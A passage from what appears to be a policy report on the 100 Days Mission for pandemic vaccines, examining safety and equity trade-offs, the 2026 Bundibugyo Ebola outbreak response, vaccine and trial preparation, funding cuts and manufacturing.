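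Safety is a harder problem, because a short trial can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A vaccine might also make later infection worse, and researchers can't see this in people until some vaccinated people are exposed to the virus. Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines*, call for close monitoring after authorisation, especially across different populations.

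CEPI replies that years of safety data on the platform would reduce the uncertainty and that the first users would be the people with the most to gain. It also says governments should pursue the 100-day goal only with the right safeguards in place. CEPI acknowledges that the trade-off between safety and efficacy still needs a full assessment, which its study did not provide. For example, platform data can reveal problems common to all mRNA vaccines, but not those caused by the new viral protein.

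Haste could damage public trust even if the vaccine turned out to be safe. In The BMJ's *The rush to create a covid-19 vaccine* (2020), published before the Mission existed, Els Torreele warned that rushing could irreparably damage public confidence. Some experts surveyed by Pencelli and colleagues argued that failing to deliver on the Mission's bold promise would weaken trust further. They recommended plainer communication and an agreed minimum of clinical data before any rollout. CEPI also wants regulators to define their standards in advance. If regulators publish those standards before an outbreak, it will be harder to accuse them of lowering them under political pressure.

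Faster development could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Hernandez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that it will unless planners include poorer regions from the start, and they note that poor countries still largely lack their own vaccine libraries. In *From private incentives to public health need*, Torreele, Wolfe and colleagues propose regional research hubs free to adapt established vaccine platforms, along with independent trial networks.

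CEPI agrees that a shorter schedule could make unequal access worse. Its remedies include factories in more regions, rules on sharing technology and money for buying doses on day 0. CEPI says COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, lacked the money to order enough doses early and remained short of supplies through much of 2021 while countries put their own populations first.

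Modelling suggests that better supply and delivery would save many lives beyond those saved by speed. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a vaccine within 100 days would have averted 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. Hernandez-Ruiz and colleagues report that this estimate rises to 11 million with more investment in manufacturing and health systems.

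Another worry is that a race for vaccines will draw money and attention away from ordinary public health work, such as finding cases and tracing their contacts. Torreele and colleagues want investment to strengthen the capacity to control outbreaks where they begin. CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) presents vaccines as one part of a response that also includes surveillance, testing, contact tracing and distancing. By CEPI's count, a COVID-19 vaccine on day 100 would have arrived when the world had just over 2 million recorded cases, far too many for a vaccine alone to contain. Lurie and Kelland report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that a 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo, a species of Ebola virus, was also far from contained after 100 days of emergency response.

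CEPI's reply settles what the plan is meant to include, but not how governments will divide their budgets. A government could fund vaccine development, neglect contact tracing, and still say it was supporting the 100 Days Mission.

### How to check a claim of 100-day readiness

Bennett and Embry argue in *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (2025) that fast vaccine development should become a routine ability that factories practise in drills. Readers can check a claim that a country or company already has a 100-day capability by asking for evidence on the following points.

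1. What starts the count, and what ends it? Experts in the survey by Pencelli and colleagues proposed starting points that ranged from publication of the pathogen's genetic sequence to an uncontrollable outbreak that kills more than 1% of those infected. These could be weeks apart.
2. Which pathogens does the claim cover? Readiness for a new coronavirus is no evidence of readiness for a virus from another family.
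3. Have people received the prototype vaccine in a trial? CEPI regards human data on safety and immune response as the minimum. If developers have only animal data, expect at least 150 days.
4. Which immune marker will regulators accept? Look for a written agreement and for an assay that gives the same result in different laboratories.
5. Can the trial sites enrol thousands of volunteers within two weeks? They need trained staff and a protocol that regulators and ethics committees have already approved.
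6. When did the factory last make and release a trial batch of a new vaccine, and how long did it take? The target is five weeks. More than three-quarters of the experts in the survey thought that factories and trial networks would fail in a pandemic without regular work beforehand.
7. Who can release the money on day 0? If a parliament or board has to vote first, add that time to the schedule.
8. What will the developer do if the vaccine needs two doses or the immune marker proves unreliable? A serious plan includes the 200-to-230-day schedule as a fallback.
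9. How many doses will exist on day 100, and who will receive them? Ask for a number that counts only filled and tested vials.
10. Has anyone timed the whole process in a single exercise? Good results for design, manufacturing and trials on separate occasions do not show that the handovers between them will work.

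## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak as a test of the plan

In May 2026 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) tested the 100-day plan. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses that cause Ebola disease in people. Scientists identified it in 2007, and it had caused only two earlier outbreaks. Vaccine researchers had therefore concentrated on its more common relative, Zaire ebolavirus (Gavi, *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*, 2026). No regulator had approved a vaccine against Bundibugyo when the outbreak began, and none has since.

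By 2 December the DRC had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

The table below counts days from 15 May, when the government declared the outbreak. Most of its dates come from WHO, CEPI and *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), an update by IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress on the Mission. A "matched" vaccine is designed for Bundibugyo. Ervebo is a licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus.

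| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| −15 | 30 April | A local laboratory tests the first samples and finds no Ebola |
| −10 | 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown, deadly illness |
| 0 | 15 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa identifies the virus, and the DRC declares an outbreak |
| 2 | 17 May | WHO announces an international emergency |
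| 17 | 1 June | CEPI announces funding for three matched vaccines |
| 48 | 2 July | The first patient joins a trial of treatments |
| 70 | 24 July | A volunteer in Oxford receives the first dose of a matched vaccine (Phase 1) |
| 80 | 3 August | Moderna's matched vaccine enters Phase 1 in Canada |
| 98 | 21 August | Doses of Ervebo reach Kinshasa |
| 161 | 23 October | The Tumaini efficacy trial (Phase 2/3) opens with Ervebo |
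| 199 | 30 November | Oxford's vaccine becomes the first matched vaccine in Tumaini |

Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) gives 26 October as the start of the Tumaini trial, which is almost certainly a mistake. Epicentre published the announcement on 23 October, and Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026) reported the first vaccinations on the same day.

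Lurie and Kelland say the first trial dose came 80 days after the first reported case, counting from the alert on 5 May. It came 70 days after the declaration and 91 days after the first known patient fell ill.

### The weeks before day 0

The virus had spread for weeks before anyone identified it. Laboratories in the DRC rely on GeneXpert, a machine that detects the genetic material of particular viruses, but its standard Ebola test cannot detect Bundibugyo. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the national biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that the first samples tested negative on 30 April and more did a couple of weeks later. Officials then sent samples to Kinshasa for specialised testing.

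By the time of the declaration, health officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (WHO, 2026). The outbreak probably began before 24 April. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the first infection occurred around 1 April (Think Global Health, *Charting Ebola Responses*, 2026), which would make the outbreak about six weeks old on day 0.

### Trial doses in two weeks

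Manufacturing was the fastest part of the response. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of Oxford's vaccine in two weeks. The vaccine uses the same viral vector, a modified chimpanzee virus, as Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, so the Serum Institute already had a production process, quality checks and agreements with Oxford and CEPI. It had used the same platform to make 400,000 doses in 16 days during a 2025 Rift Valley fever outbreak.

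Both figures are measured from the day the factory received the essential materials, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), so they exclude the time spent preparing the virus stock from which the factory grows its batches. The two weeks of manufacturing were only a fifth of the 70 days between the declaration and the first injection.

The Serum Institute also made doses at risk. By about the end of July it had stockpiled 620,000, four months before the vaccine entered an efficacy trial.

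Progress since 2020 was uneven. Oxford's team gave its first dose ten weeks after the emergency declaration, compared with twelve weeks for its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna was slower than in 2020, taking 80 days from the identification of the virus to the first dose, compared with 65 days from the release of the coronavirus sequence. A likely reason is that Moderna and the NIH had already worked on a close relative of the coronavirus, while nobody had substantial data on an mRNA vaccine for Bundibugyo.

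Patients received treatments in a trial before any volunteer received either vaccine. Researchers had agreed on the core protocol for the PARTNERS trial at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024, so they only had to add annexes for the virus and the two countries. The trial tests the antibody treatment MBP134 and the antiviral remdesivir, alone and together, against supportive care. It enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the DRC declared the outbreak, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), which calls PARTNERS the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments so far.

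### Why efficacy testing took so long

Scientists had some useful material from work on related viruses, including designs for the surface protein and blood samples from survivors. But they had little evidence that a Bundibugyo vaccine made on a fast platform would work, so they needed animal studies during the outbreak. These studies require high-security laboratories, which are scarce. CEPI had already set up an animal-testing network but found its capacity too limited and had to bring in new partners.

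Measuring immunity was another problem. The Uganda Virus Research Institute had assays, chemical supplies and survivors' blood that it could adapt to Bundibugyo, but laboratories lost time arranging transport and cross-border agreements before they could share samples. On day 100 CEPI still had no rapid way to measure an immune response to the virus, which is a serious gap because the plan depends on authorising vaccines from immune data.

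In late May, WHO's advisers judged a single-dose vaccine from IAVI, a non-profit developer, to be the most promising candidate. They expected it to need seven to nine months before an efficacy trial, while Oxford's vaccine might be available in two to three, according to The Microbiologist. IAVI's vaccine uses the same type of viral vector as Ervebo, but no factory was ready to make it, and CEPI did not announce a manufacturing partner until 30 July. Oxford's vaccine took six months to enter an efficacy trial, at least twice as long as the advisers had hoped.

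Ervebo is the clearest evidence that the supply of doses was not the only constraint. It was already licensed for another virus and held in an international stockpile. In May, WHO's advisers thought the evidence that it might protect against Bundibugyo was too weak. They changed their recommendation on 31 July after seeing new data, and the stockpile's managers released 70,000 doses, including 20,000 for a trial. The first shipment arrived on 21 August, but the first trial participant did not receive a dose until 23 October, nine weeks later.

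On day 100 the vaccine trial's organisers were still writing its protocol and preparing their applications to regulators and ethics committees. By then the treatment trial had been running for almost eight weeks. The two trials are not perfectly comparable, because patients in a treatment centre are easier to enrol than people who have been near a patient. Even so, a vaccine protocol agreed in advance could have saved much of the 12 weeks between the advisers' recommendation and the first dose.

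These delays came during a deadly epidemic. The DRC had confirmed 1,657 deaths by 1 August, a week after the first dose of Oxford's vaccine, according to UN News' *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (2026). Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, the day before that vaccine entered the Tumaini trial. The country confirmed about 4,400 of those deaths between the two dates. A faster trial would not have prevented all of them, and nobody yet knows whether the vaccine works.

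The response was also short of money. At the 100-day mark, CEPI said it needed another US$128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, had sought US$518 million for the wider response, and donors had disbursed US$333 million of that by late August. CEPI, which was appealing for funds at the time, warned that the shortage would delay the late-stage trials, but it did not estimate how many days of delay the shortage had already caused.

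### Conflict, mistrust and ring vaccination

Tumaini uses *ring vaccination*, in which health workers trace each confirmed patient's contacts and offer them a vaccine. The method concentrates doses on people at high risk and should produce results with fewer participants than an ordinary Phase 3 trial. The trial can add vaccines as they become ready, so the organisers need not start a separate trial for each one.

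Ring vaccination only works if health workers can find the contacts of infected people. Fighting in eastern DRC has restricted health workers' movements since the start of the outbreak. In the eight weeks to early December, they followed up between 79% and 84% of known contacts each week, short of WHO's target of 95%. Many infected people never reached a treatment centre. *Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 60% of deaths in the six weeks before day 100 occurred elsewhere. By day 100, the Red Cross had recorded 11 violent incidents, in which attackers injured 12 volunteers and burned an ambulance.

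Timing also limits the method, because Ervebo produces no antibodies for roughly the first ten days and so cannot protect contacts who are about to fall ill. The oral antiviral obeldesivir might protect them, and a separate trial began giving it to high-risk contacts in July.

Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, acknowledge that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak on day 100 to support a vaccine rollout. An authorised vaccine would still have helped, especially for health workers, but vaccination teams could not have reached untraced contacts.

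### How the response compares with the 100-day schedule

The Mission's three kinds of product had made very different progress by day 100. WHO had listed three genetic tests for emergency use. Treatments were in a large trial but had no approval. The two leading vaccines had only just begun Phase 1 trials, so authorisation was still far away.

Bundibugyo best fits CEPI's middle scenario, a related pathogen with limited data. Under that schedule, a regulator would have authorised a vaccine after 150 to 180 days, between 12 October and 11 November. Oxford's vaccine had not entered its efficacy trial by then. If Tumaini took eight weeks to produce a clear result and the review took three, as in the middle scenario, authorisation would come in mid-February 2027, around day 276. That is later than the 200 to 230 days CEPI allows for an unknown pathogen.

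Moderna's vaccine should be the next to enter Tumaini, and doses are already in the DRC, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). On 27 November, researchers in Uganda opened another Phase 1 trial of that vaccine, with about 224 volunteers aged one to 65, as Xinhua's *Uganda launches Africa's 1st trial of mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo Ebola* (2026) reports. Including children now should make it easier to decide later whether they can have the vaccine.

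### Comparisons with West Africa and Rwanda

The early response was much faster than in West Africa. WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after the first report of cases, compared with 138 days in 2014. The time from the first report to the first Phase 1 dose fell by more than half, even though scientists in 2014 had already begun developing vaccines against Zaire ebolavirus.

Much of that gain came from recognising the emergency sooner. In 2014, WHO declared the emergency so late that vaccine trials began only a few weeks afterwards. In 2026 the same interval was nearly ten weeks. The 2026 response therefore looks slower under the G7's definition of day 0, which is the date of the declaration.

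Ten years of investment had made early development much faster but had shortened the wait for an efficacy trial by only about a month, measured from each outbreak's emergency declaration. In March 2015, about seven and a half months after the 2014 declaration, researchers in Guinea began the ring trial that showed Ervebo worked. Oxford's vaccine entered the Tumaini trial six and a half months after the 2026 declaration.

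Rwanda responded even faster to a 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Trial doses of an experimental Marburg vaccine already existed and reached health workers within 10 days, though this does not show that the vaccine protected anyone. The PARTNERS protocol was also ready, and its researchers were enrolling patients within three weeks.

An *investigational reserve* is a store of unlicensed vaccine doses, kept so that a trial can begin as soon as an outbreak starts. Rwanda's experience shows how much time existing doses can save when they match the virus. The stock of Ervebo could not save the DRC as much time, because scientists first had to decide whether a vaccine made for a different virus was worth testing.

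### What would carry over to a fast respiratory pandemic

A rich country facing a respiratory pandemic would avoid some of these delays. It could pay for trials immediately, and researchers could reach volunteers safely. If the virus were spreading widely, they could also recruit from the general population without tracing each patient's contacts.

Animal data and reliable assays for Bundibugyo virus were missing because researchers had paid it little attention. A rich country could be equally unprepared for an unfamiliar or engineered virus, and its laboratories would also need agreements to share dangerous samples. The most useful preparations in 2026 were a factory already running a suitable platform and a trial protocol written in advance, and both would also help against a respiratory virus.

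Early authorisation could be harder to justify for a less deadly respiratory disease, because healthy people would have less to gain from taking an unproven vaccine. Bundibugyo has killed about half of confirmed patients, and by day 100 it had infected 160 health workers and killed 43 of them. Few groups could have a stronger reason to accept an unproven vaccine, yet no regulator authorised one made for Bundibugyo on Phase 1 data alone. In May, WHO's advisers wanted every candidate used only in trials (WHO, 2026). In August, Africa CDC's advisers supported giving Ervebo to frontline workers under a study protocol, but Ervebo was already licensed against another virus.

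The number of doses would also be a much larger problem. The Serum Institute's 620,000 doses are a substantial supply for ring vaccination, but even if one dose per person were enough, they would cover only about 1% of a country of 60 million.

Ebola also spreads comparatively slowly, because it passes through direct contact with body fluids and people are not usually infectious until they have symptoms. Confirmed cases in the DRC took about 12 weeks to double from their late-August total, although limited testing may have hidden some of the growth. If infections with a respiratory virus doubled every five days, they would multiply more than 4,000-fold in the nine weeks that passed between Ervebo's arrival and its first use in the trial.

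## Preparing vaccines, platforms and trial networks in advance

Much of the delay in the Bundibugyo response came from work that researchers could have done before the outbreak, such as animal studies, assays and a protocol for the vaccine trial. The table lists six preparations that a 100-day vaccine needs on day 0 and the best evidence for how long each takes to build. Most of the evidence comes from CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 and the fifth annual *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS).

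| Preparation | Evidence on build time | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype vaccines | About eight years from CEPI's founding to the first Phase 2 trial of a Nipah vaccine | CEPI has programmes in at least seven virus families |
| Platforms with licensed products | Probably more than five years for a technology now at an early stage | mRNA and viral vectors have licensed products |
| Immune markers and assays | Unpredictable for markers; months to collect survivors' blood for assays | Few markers have wide acceptance |
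| Trial networks and protocols | Months for a protocol, years for staffed sites | CEPI's network spans 38 countries |
| Regulatory pathways | 16 years from the start of African harmonisation to a working continental agency | Most regulators lack clear rules on reusing platform data |
| Investigational reserves | Weeks to make doses, but only after years of vaccine development | CEPI plans reserves against three diseases by 2031 |

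Some of these build times add up because one step depends on another. A vaccine must pass early trials before it can go into a reserve, and researchers must find an immune marker before a regulator can agree to it. CEPI expects its share of the work to cost US$3.6 billion over five years, according to Devex. CEPI's strategy does not break the total down by item.

### Listed pathogens or whole virus families

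Funders can prepare for a list of known diseases, such as Lassa fever and Nipah, or for whole virus families, including viruses that nobody has discovered yet.

Vaccines against known diseases are useful even if no pandemic comes. Lassa fever kills people in West Africa every year, and its regular outbreaks give researchers a chance to test whether a vaccine works. A licensed vaccine also gives regulators a safety record for the platform behind it. But the next dangerous virus may be a close relative of one on the list, as Bundibugyo was of Zaire ebolavirus.

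Research on a virus family can carry over to an unexpected member, as MERS research did to SARS-CoV-2 in 2020. But nobody can run an efficacy trial against a virus that infects no one, and no customer is waiting for the product, so development tends to stop after Phase 1 or 2. Related viruses may also differ too much for results to transfer. WHO's advisers wanted new data before they would recommend even a trial of Ervebo, a vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, against the related Bundibugyo virus.

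Since its founding in 2017, CEPI has worked mainly from a list of diseases, but it now plans to organise all its work by virus family. In practice it will combine the two approaches by using vaccines against known diseases as prototypes for their families, such as a Lassa vaccine for the arenaviruses and a Nipah vaccine for the paramyxoviruses. This is a sensible use of limited money, because a vaccine that people already need is more likely to be licensed and stay in production.

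The plan covers nine virus families, about three-quarters of those that WHO rates as highest risk. It leaves out the families that contain influenza, Zika and polio. Because influenza has caused several pandemics, the share of families covered overstates the share of risk covered. Other developers partly fill the gap, and regulators have already approved 18 vaccines against H5N1 bird flu. CEPI says it might add the influenza and Zika families if it raises enough money.

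A more ambitious option is a vaccine that protects against many members of a virus family and could be given to people at high risk before anyone has designed a vaccine matched to the new virus. CEPI cites modelling in which such a vaccine, had it existed in 2020, would have prevented 40–65% of COVID-19 deaths among older adults in the first year. Nobody has yet shown that a vaccine can protect people this broadly.

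### What a vaccine library would hold

CEPI wants to build a shared library of vaccine knowledge for its nine virus families, with work on some viruses taken much further than on others. For every family, the library would hold genetic sequences, the proteins that viruses use to attach to cells, and software for designing *immunogens*, the parts of a vaccine that provoke an immune response. For some viruses in each family, researchers would use AI to design immunogens and check in the laboratory that antibodies bind to them. They would turn a smaller number into complete vaccines and test these in animals and people. Only the prototype vaccines would go through both Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials.

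A virus family could therefore count as covered even if nobody has received a vaccine against any of its members, although the 100-day schedule depends on human data from a prototype vaccine.

By the end of 2031, CEPI aims to have:

- a first licence for a Lassa vaccine, and wider use of a chikungunya vaccine in poorer countries
- vaccines against Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever through Phase 2a, the early part of Phase 2, with investigational reserves of each
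- four new vaccines, each representing a virus family, in Phase 1 or beyond

Vaccine candidates against Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever had all entered Phase 2 by the end of 2025, so the new commitment is mainly to finish the trials and store the doses. The Lassa target shows how slow vaccine development is without an emergency. CEPI helped bring the first Lassa vaccine into human trials during its first five years, but a licence in 2031 would come 14 years after CEPI was founded.

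### Platforms and the rules for reusing them

A platform saves the most time once regulators have licensed a vaccine made with it, because they then know the manufacturing process and its safety record. CEPI gives the example of mRNA. The first COVID-19 vaccine took nearly a year, but updated versions for new strains were authorised in as little as two to three months. This comparison overstates the time the platform saves, since a new strain of a familiar virus is a much easier target than a new virus.

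CEPI supports more than 30 early-stage platform technologies. By 2031 it wants at least three more to have passed initial safety tests in people, with at least one in Phase 2a. Licences would probably come later, so a response before then will depend on existing platforms. According to IPPS, mRNA and viral vectors account for more than half of the platforms in use for vaccine candidates. No platform suits every outbreak, and mRNA vaccines, for instance, are hard to deliver where cold storage is scarce.

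Regulators also need rules for reusing what they learned from earlier vaccines. CEPI reports that most national regulators lack clear rules and that requirements can vary even within one agency. Writing these rules costs far less than developing a vaccine, but getting many governments to adopt them can take years. African regulators began harmonising their procedures in 2009, and the African Medicines Agency took over the work in 2025. The agency has a network of 48 trained reviewers from 16 countries, but 24 members of the African Union had not ratified its treaty by January 2026.

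### Immune markers, trial sites and reserves

In its latest review, IPPS found no newly accepted immune markers and no new use of the *animal rule*, which lets US regulators approve a product on animal evidence when a human efficacy trial is not feasible. Funding alone cannot guarantee that researchers will find a marker by a set date, because they also need vaccinated people who are later exposed to the virus, a safe challenge trial, or an animal that responds to the disease much as people do.

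Safety problems can also emerge after a regulator has approved a vaccine on immune data. The US approved Valneva's chikungunya vaccine this way in 2023, then suspended it in August 2025 after serious side effects, mostly in people over 65. The case supports CEPI's plan to monitor safety closely after authorisation. It also complicates the plan to vaccinate people at highest risk first, because older people are often among them.

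Assays are easier to plan for. In 2025, CEPI's networks included 20 laboratories for measuring immune responses and 19 partners for animal studies. CEPI and PATH, a global health non-profit, are preparing guidance to cut the time it takes to collect survivors' blood from months to weeks.

A trial protocol, such as the PARTNERS protocol that researchers used in both Rwanda and the DRC, is the quickest item to prepare. Trial sites take longer because they need trained staff and regular work. IPPS found that South Africa hosted about 40% of the trials in Africa between 2020 and 2025 that tested products against IPPS priority diseases. In Kenya, local institutions led only 5 of 107 trials, while the University of Oxford led 14. Foreign sponsors give the sites regular work, but a budget cut abroad can leave them idle.

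Once a suitable vaccine exists, a manufacturer can make a reserve of investigational doses in weeks, as the Serum Institute did with Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine. Someone must then test the doses as they age and replace them when they expire. A reserve is also of little use without a trial ready to use it. CEPI credits both existing doses and preparation across the health system for Rwanda's ability to start its 2024 Marburg vaccine trial in ten days.

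### Treatments and tests

The Mission aims to have at least two treatment candidates ready for Phase 2 trials against each of the highest-risk virus families. The world is far from this goal. Apart from COVID-19, IPPS found treatments in Phase 3 only against Ebola, mpox and chikungunya.

One reason is that drug developers have no close equivalent of a vaccine platform. Most treatments are either small-molecule drugs, which need new chemistry for each target, or antibodies, which are faster to design but expensive to manufacture. Companies also have little reason to pay for early research on a drug that may never have a market. In 2025 IPPS and its partners designed a Therapeutics Development Coalition to share that risk, beginning with two virus families, but it had little initial funding.

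In a trial of 5,000 adults, one dose of a long-acting influenza drug gave about 76% protection over a full season. A drug like this could partly substitute for a vaccine if it also worked against a pandemic strain.

Diagnostic tests can be much faster to develop, and WHO had listed three for Bundibugyo by day 100. But IPPS found that tests for new threats routinely miss the 100-day target. In a 2025 study by IPPS and two partners, more than 90% of those consulted named access to clinical samples as a critical constraint. Developers also face different rules in each country, and WHO had published standard technical requirements for tests for only one priority pathogen, the virus that causes COVID-19.

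IPPS recommends building pandemic tests into everyday care. If clinics use a machine for influenza every winter, they already have trained staff and a supply chain when a cartridge for a new virus arrives. Regular sales also give the manufacturer a reason to stay in business. National lists of essential tests help manufacturers judge what governments will buy, but only seven countries had published one by late 2025.

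### What the scorecard shows

IPPS tracks 13 diseases in an annual scorecard, including at least one from each of WHO's priority virus families. At least five have an approved vaccine: COVID-19, Ebola, mpox, chikungunya and H5N1 influenza. At least seven have no approved treatment: Lassa, Marburg, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, chikungunya, H5N1 and Hantaan virus. The H5N1 entry understates the treatments available, because doctors already use general influenza drugs such as oseltamivir against it. For Hantaan virus, which damages the kidneys, IPPS found no approved product of any kind and no candidate in human trials.

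The only new products approved in 2025 were a chikungunya vaccine and two COVID-19 treatments, all for diseases that already had approved products. Ten vaccine candidates entered Phase 1, but only one, against mpox, advanced to Phase 3. Late-stage trials still depend heavily on outbreaks, so candidates accumulate in the early phases.

The funding figures are a year older than the product figures. They cover the 2024 financial year, before the largest cuts.

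| Research funding | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|
| COVID-19, all products | Down 18%, to US$1.5 billion |
| Other priority diseases, excluding two new to the scorecard | Down 29% |
| Vaccines | Down 8% |
| Treatments | Down 39% |
| Tests | Down 34% |
| Platforms | Up 21% |

Funding for treatments fell by 63% in 2023 and fell again in 2024, to less than a quarter of its 2022 level. Vaccine funding held up mainly because a large increase from one US agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), offset a US$342 million fall in spending by industry. The US government was the largest funder for 10 of the 13 diseases.

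### The American cuts and what followed

In August 2025 BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable vaccine under development at Emory University. The US government valued the cuts at US$500 million, or about US$23 million per project, though IPPS thinks the total was probably the maximum value of the contracts. The US also closed a programme for next-generation COVID-19 vaccines and a group of antiviral research centres that had received about US$577 million. It dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, which in 2022 had promised CEPI US$150 million over three years.

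Work on mRNA vaccines continued after the cancellations. Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine entered its first trial a year later, and a WHO-backed programme has passed mRNA technology to 11 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries. The loss is greater for early-stage ideas, such as vaccines that need no injection or cold storage, because they have few other funders. The US accounted for 72% of the mRNA candidates in human trials, and IPPS found no other government filling the gap. Britain, France and Germany were cutting their aid or research budgets, partly to pay for defence.

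CEPI is trying to raise US$2.5 billion for its new strategy, on top of US$1.1 billion already secured. In September 2026 Norway pledged US$106 million and the UK up to US$134 million (CEPI, 2026), together about a tenth of what CEPI still needed. Ethiopia promised continued support, and the European Union and Singapore have also backed the plan. The British pledge of up to £100 million is down from £160 million in CEPI's previous funding round, as Devex reported at the time.

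As defence budgets grow, some advocates want to present pandemic preparation as a form of defence. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) summarises proposals, developed with CEPI and RAND Europe, for health and defence ministries to plan investments together and set up permanent funding arrangements. These arrangements could let developers start work without waiting for an emergency appeal like the one during the Bundibugyo outbreak.

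Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral research group READDI, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem" in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). This is largely true of trial sites, reserves and abandoned candidates, but less true of immune markers, which researchers may fail to find even with ample funding.

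### The UN declaration

Governments planned to adopt a declaration on pandemics by consensus at a UN meeting on 25 September 2026, but the US and a few other countries objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the US, Israel and Argentina against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

In a draft declaration dated 28 July, United Nations members pledged to promote investment in research and manufacturing across more regions, to increase the supply of vaccines, treatments and tests "within the first 100 days of a pandemic threat" (United Nations, 2026). This goes further than the Mission, which does not require large supplies of vaccine by day 100. But the draft's paragraph on this investment includes no budget or deadline, and the declaration is not binding (allAfrica, 2026).

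Later changes to the draft were mostly minor, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*. One brought forward a review of progress from five years to three. In March CEPI (2026) had asked governments to monitor more closely what their preparedness spending achieved.

A binding agreement is taking longer. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after three years of talks, but countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. IPPS had called for a final text by May 2026, but negotiators were still working on it in late July.

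### How preparation decays

Development of a vaccine or treatment can stop without any announcement. IPPS classes a candidate as inactive if it finds no sign of work for three years. All three treatments in development against MERS had become inactive under this rule. Two Lassa vaccines were also dropped from the count after their developers removed them from their websites. Stricter counting explains part of the decline in the scorecard, but these products would still be unavailable in an outbreak.

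Some work ends for commercial reasons. The only late-stage test for Marburg disappeared when its German developer, Midge Medical, closed in late 2024. The drug company Ascletis abandoned an mpox treatment to focus on metabolic disease. Other work ends with the outbreak that prompted it. Researchers stopped a trial of the drug favipiravir against Ebola because there were too few new cases. Funding for chikungunya treatments fell by 95% in 2024, to US$0.5 million.

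Written plans rarely show that staff have left or supplies have expired, so the best check is a drill that uses real materials. CEPI distinguishes a tabletop exercise, in which people only talk through their response, from a functional exercise, in which they carry out tasks but only simulate moving supplies. In a live-fire drill, people move real supplies, so only a live-fire drill would expose a missing export permit or a freezer full of expired chemicals.

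CEPI is running a practice vaccine response with H5N1 to find problems in the handovers between organisations. A research institute in Houston designs the key protein, the Serum Institute makes the vaccine, and two British agencies test it in ferrets and check its potency. But CEPI plans exercises with only four to six countries by 2031, and in January 2026 IPPS warned that the systems for launching a rapid response had still not been tested enough.

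Planners can look for simpler warning signs between drills. A supply contract may have lapsed, a trial site may not have enrolled a volunteer for a year, or the investigators named in a protocol may have changed jobs. Drills that take longer each time are another warning. Planners also need to check funding promises, because several countries in CEPI's previous round pledged money for less than the full five years.

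The monitoring may also lapse, because IPPS is due to close in March 2027 and, in January 2026, was still looking for a way to continue the scorecard after that.

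## Building factories and producing enough doses

Prototype vaccines, trial networks and agreed rules can get a vaccine authorised quickly, but the number of people it protects then depends on factories. In 2020 a company converted a working drug plant to make a new vaccine in about six months. New vaccine plants have taken more than three years from announcement to first doses.

### How factories make an mRNA vaccine

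Production starts with DNA. Technicians insert the gene for a viral protein into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into bacteria. The bacteria copy it as they multiply in a tank. Technicians then extract and purify the plasmids and cut the rings open to make straight templates.

The remaining steps need no living cells. Enzymes use the templates to assemble mRNA from chemical building blocks. The factory purifies the mRNA, then mixes it with lipids, fatty molecules that form a tiny protective particle around it and help it enter the body's cells. A sterile filling line puts the finished liquid into vials.

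Making the DNA in bacteria is the slow part of the process. In *The Need for Manufacturing Speed*, Anyadiegwu, Hesselink and Kromann describe how manufacturers must select a productive strain, store a bank of identical cells and then remove bacterial contaminants from the DNA. CEPI, where all three work, is paying for research into synthetic DNA, which would avoid growing bacteria. Afrigen, a South African company, is making a Rift Valley fever vaccine from both kinds of DNA to compare them.

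BioNTech's factory in Marburg, Germany, could make enough mRNA for about eight million doses in a single batch (BioNTech, 2021). The company's laboratory and a German government institute both tested the finished vaccine before release.

### How factories make a viral-vector vaccine

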